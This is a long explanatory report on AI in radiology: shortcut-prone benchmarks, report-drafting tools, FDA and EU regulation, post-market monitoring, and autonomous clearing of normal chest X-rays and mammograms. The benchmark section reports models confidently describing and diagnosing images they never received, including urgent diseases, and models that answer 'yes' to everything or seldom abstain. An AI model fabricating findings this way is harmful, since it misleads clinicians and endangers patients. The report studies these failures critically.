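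| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had a different one. Qwen, MedGemma and Gemma-4-26B used the image, but all three left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Gemma-4-26B was the most accurate of the five models, at 68.8%.

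The researchers also covered the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the disease. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the three models' correct answers. Two radiologists tested on a similar set had rates on either side of that range, at 13.3% and 38.4%. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked area, so this test is weaker evidence than the swaps.

Two radiologists from the research team also answered 200 of the questions, half of them about X-rays without the finding. They scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. All three of the team's radiologists then read 80 X-rays that showed the finding, and scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on those 80 cases by answering "yes" every time. A comparison with radiologists therefore means very little unless it includes enough normal cases. The mock examination in the Harrison.Rad report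 uses two formats. About half of the 30 X-rays in the older format were normal, which penalised candidates who reported disease too often. The newer format has only abnormal cases, so it cannot test for this.

The study did not test any leading commercial models, but a Stanford team had found a related problem in several of them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the questions included the extra instructions that testers commonly add, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

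The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases much more often, including heart attacks and skin cancer that would need urgent action. First author Mohammad Asadi told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, "They could make very rare, very specific things up." If an image failed to upload in a clinic, the model could produce a diagnosis anyway.

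To see how much this affects test scores, the team compared accuracy with and without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six widely used tests, and medical tests were among the easiest to answer this way. The team then trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large question set about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, the small model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have done so through patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

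The Stanford researchers still accept that models can process images, according to The Decoder. Radiology's Last Exam provides evidence of this, because every case in its first version came with the same instruction and no patient details. A model without the image would have had no information about the case, so Gemini 3.0 Pro must have got its 51% from the scans. This makes the test more convincing than those with higher scores but more informative questions.

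Some newer models still answer when they should abstain. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models an option to abstain and then blanked, removed or replaced the mammogram. InternVL and Qwen abstained much more often, but MedGemma hardly ever did. Hospitals can run the same check before buying a product, because reports that barely change when the scan is removed aren't based on it.

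### What drafts do to speed and errors

Drafting tools are meant to save radiologists time on dictating and typing. Researchers at Northwestern University in Illinois reported the first large measurement of the time saved in JAMA Network Open in 2025. Their own model drafted reports on about 12,000 X-rays in the university's hospitals, and they compared these with a similar number that radiologists reported without drafts. The average time per report was 160 seconds with drafts and 189 seconds without, a saving of 15.5%. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy.

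The university has a commercial interest in the result because it built the system and has been working to sell it. The comparison was not randomised. The accuracy review is reassuring only about large effects. If the 800 reports were split evenly and 3% of those without drafts had an important error, a rise to 5% with drafts could easily have been mistaken for chance.

In late 2026 the radiologist Nina Kottler presented larger gains. According to Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, her figures came from eight million CT and X-ray reports and showed that drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays. Kottler has been a senior executive for clinical AI at Radiology Partners, a large American radiology company that develops its own AI software. Hall does not explain how the company's radiologists worked without drafts. Hall also gives no error rates, so the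 figures are evidence only about speed.

It is also unclear what a 31% gain in efficiency means. If radiologists finish 31% more reports an hour, each report takes 24% less time. Langlotz estimates that examination work takes up two thirds of a radiologist's time. If all of it sped up as much as the X-ray reporting did, it would free up about 16% of the day. That would be a substantial saving for a busy department, but far from enough to replace most of its radiologists.

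Models can also check a finished report. In *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds*, Yesil (2026) reports that a general-purpose model found more errors in the text of reports than radiologists did, and found them almost ten times faster. Such a check could catch a report that puts a fracture in the left wrist in one sentence and the right wrist in the next, but not a fracture that the report never mentions.

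### Checking a fluent draft

A radiologist who signs a draft has to compare each statement with the scan and also search for anything the draft has left out. The first check is fairly easy because the text shows where to look, but the text gives no help with the second. A draft can read "heart size normal, lungs clear" whether the lungs are clear or the model missed a nodule. Experiments on automation bias with mammograms found that readers missed more cancers when the software had left them unmarked, and a well-written report that seems complete may be more reassuring than a missing mark.

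An invented example shows how much depends on this search. Suppose that 100 scans show an important finding. A radiologist working alone misses 10 of them, the model's drafts miss 15, and 5 findings are among both sets of misses. If the radiologist searches every scan as carefully as before and also reads the draft, only those 5 are missed. If the radiologist just checks what the draft mentions, all 15 are missed. For a radiologist who skips the full search on a share *f* of the scans:

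findings missed = 5 × (1 − f) + 15 × f = 5 + 10f

The draft reduces the number of missed findings only if *f* is below one half. Drafts of the same accuracy can make patients safer in one department and less safe in another. A large gain in speed could come from less typing or from a shorter search, and the time saved isn't enough to tell which.

How confident a model's text sounds is little help in deciding which scans need a closer look. In Lotfinia's study, the models were on average slightly less confident in correct answers that depended on the marked area than in correct answers that did not. Asadi's team found that when models explained images they had never received, the explanations looked no different from those of real images.

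Longer drafts also take longer to check. MedGemma's drafts in Seoul had a median length of 275 words, which would take more than a minute to read at 240 words a minute, and many of those words described normal anatomy. AIRead's ten-word drafts are quicker to check but give less detail about what the model assessed. Even for AIRead, the raters thought only 58% of reports were usable without edits, so a radiologist would have to find the other 42% before correcting them.

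Radiologists who look at the scan before opening the draft, as Wu recommends for residents, should still do their own search for abnormalities, and the draft would still save them some typing. Departments could test whether radiologists keep searching by occasionally removing a known finding from a draft and counting how often they add it back before signing.

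## 2018 to 2026: What regulators require before and after sale

Hospitals can do little testing before they buy a program, so they depend on what regulators require of its maker. In the United States, the FDA clears most radiology software by comparing it with a product already on the market. In Europe, independent inspection bodies review the software instead. Both systems focus on the period before sale, although a program can lose accuracy later, at a new hospital or after an update.

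### Device classes and the 510(k) route

US law divides medical devices into three classes, defined in a Federal Register notice (2025). Class I devices need only meet the general rules that apply to every device. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", such as performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life or may pose an unreasonable risk, and for which the other controls are not enough. Their makers need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. ImageChecker went through that process in 1998, but most radiology AI now belongs to class II.

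The maker of a class II device usually needs 510(k) clearance, which requires showing the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can request a De Novo classification, which creates a category that later applicants can cite.

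The test compares a new program with an existing product, so the program can pass without evidence that either one helps patients. A cleared device can also serve as the predicate for the next one, so a new product may be several comparisons removed from any product that required direct evidence.

The FDA recognises four types of radiology software that interpret images for a reader:

| Type | Regulation | What the software does |
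|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | 892.2070 | Marks places where there may be a finding |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | 892.2060 | Assesses a suspicious finding that the user has identified |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | 892.2090 | Marks findings and assesses them |
| Triage (CADt) | 892.2080 | Alerts staff to scans that may be urgent |

The type of software determines what its maker has to test. Comments that the American College of Radiology sent to the FDA in February 2026 indicate that the special controls for detection and diagnosis software include evidence that readers do better with it. Triage software has different controls, and its makers generally test whether it flags the right scans quickly enough, not whether radiologists become more accurate with it. Reader studies are more demanding, but they are still laboratory tests, like those that overstated the benefit of computer-aided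 detection in the 1990s.

### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June. The FDA authorised 65 of these devices in 2018, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025.

Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorized. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study that counted 1,430 devices up to the end of 2025, of which 1,094 were for radiology. The 510(k) route accounted for 1,376 of the 1,430. IntuitionLabs found another 135 radiology devices among the FDA's early 2026 decisions, which brings the radiology total to about 1,230.

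Many of the 1,230 devices do not read scans. In one version of the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 64 radiology devices have decision dates between July and September 2025. Only 11 carry the product codes for detection, diagnosis or triage, and two of those are for dentists. The rest include MRI and CT scanners, ultrasound machines, and software that processes images or measures anatomy. If that quarter was typical, roughly 200 of the 1,230 devices interpret images in the way the 2016 forecasters had in mind.

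The FDA also warns that the list is incomplete. Staff find devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, so they may miss a device whose summary never mentions AI.

### Updating a model after clearance

A company may want to retrain its model after clearance because it has collected more scans or hospitals have bought new scanners. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company normally has to file again. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, by Innolitics, another consultancy, gives a median review time of 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k) applications in the second quarter of 2026, and 29 days for "Special" 510(k)s, a shorter route for some changes to a company's own device.

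In December 2024 the FDA finalised its guidance on a third option, the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again.

For example, the maker of software that detects lung clots could plan to retrain it on scans from two more scanner manufacturers. The company could promise to release the new version only if sensitivity stayed above 90% and specificity above 88% on a set of test scans. Extending the software to brain haemorrhage would need a new application. A stronger plan would use fresh test scans for each release, so that the company could not pick whichever version happened to suit the old ones.

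Few devices have such plans so far. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had one.

### What makers had to show

The FDA's public summaries leave out most of what companies submit, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct the evidence behind a clearance, but they can check whether anyone has tested the product on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, matched the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 with trial registers and published research. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 devices had posted results. Three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, complications or readmissions to hospital.

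These shares make the evidence look somewhat worse than it is. The total includes scanners and image-processing software, which nobody would expect to be tested in a trial that measures deaths. A search by product can also miss a trial registered under the name of a screening method. But even if only 300 of the devices were marketed with claims that called for such a trial, three would still be 1%.

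An earlier review of the FDA's summaries for 691 devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, had a similar result. Of those summaries, 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes.

Clearance is weak evidence that a program will work at other hospitals, because many of the models in Mousa's count were tested on data from a single hospital.

Results for separate groups of patients are even scarcer. Lunde found that most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients and few subgroup analyses, and that they often excluded vulnerable people. Subgroup results from small studies would also be imprecise. If a test set contains 150 people with the disease and a tenth of them belong to a particular ethnic group, the sensitivity for that group depends on 15 people. A sensitivity of about 90% would then have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage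 points, so a maker could report the figure without knowing whether the software missed more disease in that group.

### The attempt to exempt experienced companies

In October 2025 the Australian radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt the four types of software in the table from 510(k) review if the maker already had a relevant clearance. A company with one cleared triage product could then have sold new triage products without review. A company with a clearance for any one of the other three types could have sold new products of all three. In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, train users and give them more information.

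Harrison.ai blamed regulation for the limited use of AI in American radiology compared with Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. There is a reasonable argument for shifting effort from review to monitoring, because a review based on old scans from a few hospitals will miss many of the problems that appear in use. The idea was not entirely new. The American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals* (2021) describes an earlier government proposal to exempt many radiology programs from 510(k) review. The Biden administration withdrew that proposal in April 2021.

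The FDA received more than 45 comments on the exemption petition, most of them opposed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, and that prospective trials of medical AI were still relatively rare. The American College of Radiology proposed conditions without endorsing the petition or rejecting it outright. These included a public summary of each exempt device and a rule that companies could sell only to sites that report to a national registry.

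By law, the exemption takes effect automatically if the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before that deadline. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* sets out its reasons. The most persuasive comes from the FDA's own files. For one product code, the FDA had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. A hold can result from poor paperwork as well as from a poor product, but this record undermines the claim that one clearance shows a company can test its next product properly.

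Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA answered that a doctor often cannot know whether the software is right about an individual patient. In breast screening, for instance, it may take a biopsy to tell a correct mark from a false one. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA's answer, since readers in them often followed the software when it was wrong.

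The FDA pointed companies to change control plans instead. These cover planned changes to a product that the FDA has already reviewed, which is less than Harrison.ai wanted.

### The clearances and designations of 2026

Some software the FDA now reviews is built on foundation models, which developers train broadly on large collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks. In January 2026 the FDA cleared an expanded version of Aidoc's triage software with 11 new indications, AuntMinnie reported. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a clearance in September for Chest XRay, a detection program built on such a model. The program marks nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lung, such as pneumothorax.

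The clearance covers only those four uses, whatever else the underlying model may have learned. DeepHealth says European hospitals already use software based on the same model for more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports the company's claim that its chest X-ray program was one of the first of this kind to be cleared.

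Software that drafts reports has an even broader task. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its First Read software a breakthrough designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). First Read analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. The designation gives a company priority in review and more contact with the FDA but does not permit it to sell the product. More than 1,200 devices have received one since the programme began in 2016, so a designation is not a strong sign of quality.

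It is hard to know what a report-drafting program should be compared with. A program that detects four kinds of finding can have a sensitivity and specificity for each, but a draft may mention hundreds of findings, most of them too rare to test separately. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper to collect views on generative AI devices. The paper sets no requirements, and according to AuntMinnie it covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale, foundation models and agents.

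In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance in a way that could allow wider use of language models in radiology. The change probably leaves the most room for models that handle only text, such as those that summarise a patient's record, because software that analyses medical images is still a medical device under US law.

### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and classifies software by the harm a wrong result could cause the patient. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if a decision based on that information could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Most radiology software therefore falls into IIa or IIb, although a program that guides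 treatment of acute stroke may be in class III.

For any class above I, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to inspect devices. The notified body examines the company's quality system and clinical evidence. The company can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the Union. Under the previous rules, companies could certify much of their software themselves as class I. Under transitional provisions, some older products can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers have applied for new certificates and don't change the design significantly.

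European makers don't have to show equivalence to an earlier product, but their evidence isn't necessarily stronger, because they can still base some of their case on data from a similar device. The public also sees less of the evidence than in the United States, since the Regulation requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. After sale, makers must keep collecting data on how the device performs, report serious incidents and, from class IIa upwards, write periodic safety reports.

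The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so the category includes nearly all radiology software that interprets scans. Makers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitably representative data, check it for bias, and keep automatic logs. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act requires that those people be aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

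The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, they did not yet apply to radiology products at the end of 2026, and the Medical Device Regulation remained the main protection for patients.

### What a hospital can measure

Recalls deal with some failures after sale. In the review of 691 devices that IntuitionLabs cites, companies had recalled 5.8%, or about 40, mostly because of software defects. But a company can recall a product only after somebody notices the defect, and a gradual loss of sensitivity is hard to notice because each missed scan looks normal.

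The easiest things for a hospital to track are the scanner and protocol that produced the images, the version of the software that analysed them, and the number of scans it flagged. If a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and 1% of patients have the disease, it will flag about 108 of every 1,000 scans, 9 from patients with the disease and 99 from patients without it. If a new scanner lowers specificity to 85%, the total rises to about 158. Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than 20, so the hospital would see the problem within the first 1,000 scans.

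If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% instead, the number of flags only drops from 108 to 107. To detect the fall in sensitivity, the hospital must find out which patients had the disease and count how many the software missed. At 1% prevalence, only about 10 patients in 1,000 scans have the disease.

| | 1,000 scans | 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 100 |
| Expected misses at 90% sensitivity | 1 | 10 |
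| Expected misses at 80% sensitivity | 2 | 20 |
| Number of misses that triggers an investigation | 3 or more | 16 or more |
| Chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90% | 7% | 4% |
| Chance of noticing a fall to 80% | 32% | 87% |

With 1,000 scans, the hospital would fail to detect a doubling of missed disease about two-thirds of the time. A department doing 50 of these scans a day would need 200 working days to collect 10,000. Even then, it would have only about 10 diseased patients from any group that makes up a tenth of the total, so it could not tell whether the software had become worse for that group.

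The calculation also assumes that the hospital eventually learns about every patient with the disease. Many hospitals never do, because a patient whose scan was cleared may go elsewhere when symptoms appear.

### Registries and accreditation

Hospitals can collect enough cases more quickly by pooling their data. The American College of Radiology launched a registry for this purpose, Assess-AI, in November 2024. It collects the software's results, patient demographics, technical details of the scan and output from the radiologist's report. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site is compared with national benchmarks and with similar facilities. If a site's figures worsen while others with the same product stay steady, the cause is probably local, such as a new protocol. If they worsen everywhere after an update, the update is the likely cause.

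Pooling ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each provides about 100 patients with the disease, but a serious failure at one hospital would barely change the average. The registry also relies on agreement between the software and the radiologist's report, which is easy to measure but can mislead. The falling rejection rates that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed would appear as an improvement even if the radiologists had simply stopped checking. Comparing a sample of reports with biopsies, later scans or a second radiologist's blind reading would help to show whether they had. Such comparisons are even more necessary where software issues reports without a radiologist, as some European certificates allow, because there is no routine radiologist's report to compare.

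Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live in the registry, with dozens more preparing to join. In 2026 the American College of Radiology's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* reports that the parameter covers choosing a product, testing it before use, monitoring it and protecting patients' privacy. Facilities that follow it can earn the ARCH-AI designation. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reports that the College expects its council to approve formal accreditation in spring 2027.

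Nobody pays American radiology practices specifically for this work. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the College warned that large institutions might be able to absorb the cost, while most practices, especially small ones, would have to rely on manufacturers' assurances.

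## 2022 to 2026: Scans reported with no radiologist

At least two products have European certificates to report some scans alone, and both may do so only for normal scans. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had a certificate for chest X-rays since March 2022. Vara's software has had one for screening mammograms since September 2026.

### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

When ChestLink is confident that a chest X-ray shows nothing a doctor would need to act on, it writes a normal report and sends it to the hospital's picture archive. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, including many that turn out to be normal. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for leaving these to radiologists. Radiologists often disagree about abnormal X-rays, and they know the patient's history, which the software does not have. Oxipit therefore wants ChestLink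 to clear only images that any radiologist would call normal.

When a clinic buys ChestLink, Oxipit first runs it on the clinic's old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear. Radiologists and Oxipit staff then check its reports on new patients before it reports alone.

The certificate puts ChestLink in class IIb, one step below the class for software whose errors could cause death. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis by a consultancy with no financial ties to Oxipit, infers that the company persuaded the inspectors at TÜV Rheinland that a missed abnormality would not be fatal. That assumption is reasonable for an outpatient X-ray that might otherwise wait three months for a report, but less clearly so in an emergency department. Hardian found no public statement of which patients the certificate covers.

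At first the only evidence came from Oxipit. Its *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports more than 500,000 X-rays in supervised pilots, a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors. The last two claims can both be true only if someone judged every missed abnormality unimportant. If 100,000 of those X-rays were abnormal, ChestLink would have cleared 1,000 of them at that sensitivity.

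Louis Plesner of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues later tested ChestLink independently on X-rays of 1,529 patients from hospitals in the Copenhagen area. According to AuntMinnie, two chest radiologists set the standard and a third settled disagreements. The radiologists judged 429 X-rays normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of these (28%), or 7.8% of all the X-rays. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, so it also cleared about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. About one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was therefore abnormal by the radiologists' standard, although Plesner said the team found no major mistake.

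Almost three quarters of the Danish patients had an abnormal X-ray, so a cleared scan was more likely to be a mistake than it would be in primary care, where most X-rays are normal. Oxipit (2022) summarises a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. If 20% of 10,000 such X-rays were abnormal, ChestLink would clear 2,912 normal X-rays and 4 abnormal ones, or about one wrong report in 730.

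These results also depend on what counts as normal, and radiologists have no agreed definition. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* gives the example of an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, whose "normal" X-ray may look different from a healthy young person's. A looser definition lets the software clear more scans and makes its errors look rarer.

ChestLink's caution about which X-rays it clears is important. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, the Oxipit product that assists radiologists, on 1,470 patients. ChestEye labelled 1,089 X-rays as free of heart and lung findings, and 93 of those labels (8.5%) were wrong. A hospital that treated an assistive program's "no findings" as a final report would be taking a risk that no regulator had assessed.

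### How far ChestLink has spread

The clearest reports of use come from Lithuania, and all of them originate with Oxipit. Its *Knowledge hub* describes a large public clinic in Vilnius that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month, where the software reports up to 80% of routine healthy X-rays without a radiologist. That is more than twice the share of normal X-rays it cleared in Finland, perhaps because people who come for health checks are younger. A company release, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*, gives a figure of 40% for a clinic in Kaunas.

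A hospital in Cyprus was more cautious. AuntMinnieEurope reports that it chose Oxipit after comparing three companies on more than 700 cases, but took a semi-autonomous version that fills in reports in advance. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the medical imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit's ChestLink. The acquisition may bring ChestLink to more hospitals.

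In the United Kingdom, a hospital cannot let ChestLink report alone, even though it has a European certificate, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report. There is also little public support for this. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

### Vara's certificate for mammograms

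In October 2025, according to Vara (2025), the company received a certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader, so one radiologist still reads every mammogram. On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certificate for "autonomous triage". The software reports mammograms it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. A programme that now uses two readers could therefore save readings on those other mammograms too. The certificate applies only to organised screening and excludes women with symptoms.

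Vara cites PRAIM, the large German study, as its main evidence. The Next Web points out in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that PRAIM did not test AI clearing mammograms alone, since two radiologists read every mammogram in the study. PRAIM's calculation that radiologists could have left the mammograms tagged normal unread is more relevant, but it counts only cancers that the radiologists found. The notified body, which Vara has not named, may have seen more evidence than Vara has published.

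No screening programme is known to have adopted autonomous triage by early December 2026. The certificate permits sale, but national guidelines determine how programmes read mammograms, and the German guideline requires two radiologists to read each one. Vara wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow" and presented the certificate as a basis for guidelines. The company's statements that its software serves more than 50% or 60% of the German programme refer to assisted reading.

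Other countries are further behind. According to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026), Ireland's health service was only "exploring" AI in October, in response to rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. Radiographers take the images, so software that reads mammograms would do little to ease that shortage.

### What Vara's monitoring can notice

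Vara says the certificate depended less on the accuracy of its model than on a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON chooses each site's operating point, the threshold below which a mammogram counts as clearly normal. It then tracks changes in the site's mammography machines, the state of the software, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. Vara's announcement does not give the limits.

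There is good independent evidence that sites need their own thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's system in the British screening service. After a retrospective study of 115,973 mammograms, the researchers ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to recalibrate the threshold. If nobody had noticed the difference and the software had been reporting alone, it might have cleared far more mammograms than planned.

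A shift like that changes the share of cleared mammograms within days. A gradual loss of cancers is much harder to detect, as with other software. PRAIM's sites each screened roughly 23,000 women a year. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a site that size finds about 140 a year, and in most years chance alone moves the count by up to 23 in either direction. If the software began to clear one in ten of the cancers that radiologists used to find, the count would fall by only 14.

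Pooling helps if the same fault affects every site. Vara says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, which at the same rate would mean about 1,500 cancers. A loss of one in ten would be 150 fewer a month, about twice the drop that chance would usually produce. The monitoring would therefore probably catch a bad software update that affected every site, but it could easily miss a slow decline at one hospital.

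Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. The Next Web reports that this requirement will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. It is debatable whether ATMON qualifies, because a program does the monitoring and people become involved again only after it raises an alarm.

### Studies of leaving mammograms unread

In the most relevant trial so far, Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, and colleagues compared two ways of reading the mammograms of more than 30,000 women, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI classed low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

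The AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by the French cancer institute (Institut national du cancer, 2026). If that counts readings, the software cleared about 64% of the women. The cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 (an increase of 15.2%, 95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The recall rate rose by 14.8% and failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Both rates rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with three-dimensional mammography.

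This is encouraging, but the extra cancers must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI's help, since the cleared ones could not add any. That gain could hide a smaller loss among the cleared scans, which would show up only as interval cancers. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, does not recommend using it this way. In a disclaimer to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, the company says Transpara is authorised in the United States and Europe as a reading aid, and that its analysis should never be the only basis for decisions about a patient.

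Several studies have simulated the same idea on old mammograms:

| Study | Mammograms or women | What the simulation removed | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish, 2020 | 547 women with cancer, 6,817 without | All reading of the lowest scores | None that radiologists had found |
| WashU Medicine | 11,592 mammograms | The 34.9% the AI called negative | None (55 found per 10,000 either way) |
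| Dutch, 2025 | Over 40,000 mammograms | 38% of the radiologists' workload | Detection rate unchanged |

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes the Swedish study. In the Dutch study, reported in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI decided alone only when it was confident. In the simulation by WashU Medicine, leaving the negative mammograms unread would also have reduced callbacks from 1,159 to 897 and biopsies from 200 to 190 per 10,000 women. Supporters of autonomous clearing often leave out this benefit, which arises because a radiologist who reads a healthy woman's mammogram can only agree that it is normal or raise a false alarm.

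A study's design can also produce a result of "no cancers missed". *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports that its system could remove 43.8% of examinations without missing a cancer. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest score of any cancer in the test set, so the system could not miss any of those cancers, but it could still miss cancers in new women. If a test set has 80 cancers, the chance that the next cancer scores lower than all of them is 1 in 81, and another 80 cancers would on average include about one that the software cleared.

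### Is AI right 99.97% of the time on the scans it clears?

At a forum in March 2026, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network in New York State, praised the AI that his hospitals use for mammograms. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* quotes him as saying that for women not considered high risk, a negative result is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000", which is a negative predictive value of 99.97%. The article mentions no study behind this figure. On the same panel, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, suggested letting AI read mammograms first.

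In the opening example, 80 of 10,000 women had cancer. Software that cleared 6,000 of the women at random would miss about 48 cancers and still have a negative predictive value of 99.2%. The claimed value of 99.97% is only 0.77 percentage points higher, but it would mean missing 6,000 × 0.0003 = 1.8 cancers instead of 48.

A University of California, Los Angeles study helps test whether this is plausible. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that Hannah Milch and colleagues examined 26,693 ordinary mammograms and 4,824 three-dimensional ones, and used a state cancer registry to find cancers diagnosed within a year. On ordinary mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the software flagged 41.8% of examinations as intermediate or elevated risk and had a sensitivity of 94%. It would have cleared the other 58%, a share close to that of the 6,000 women cleared in the example. At that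 sensitivity, it would miss about 5 of the example's 80 cancers, giving a negative predictive value of 99.92%.

The same software would reach 99.97% if only 29 women in 10,000 had cancer, because it would miss about 1.7 cancers among the 5,820 women it cleared. Low-risk women have less cancer, and a short follow-up finds fewer of the cancers present, so Lubarsky's figure could be accurate and still be weak evidence of how well the software works. In MASAI, radiologists found 6 cancers among 30,464 women with low scores, which gives 99.98% before counting interval cancers.

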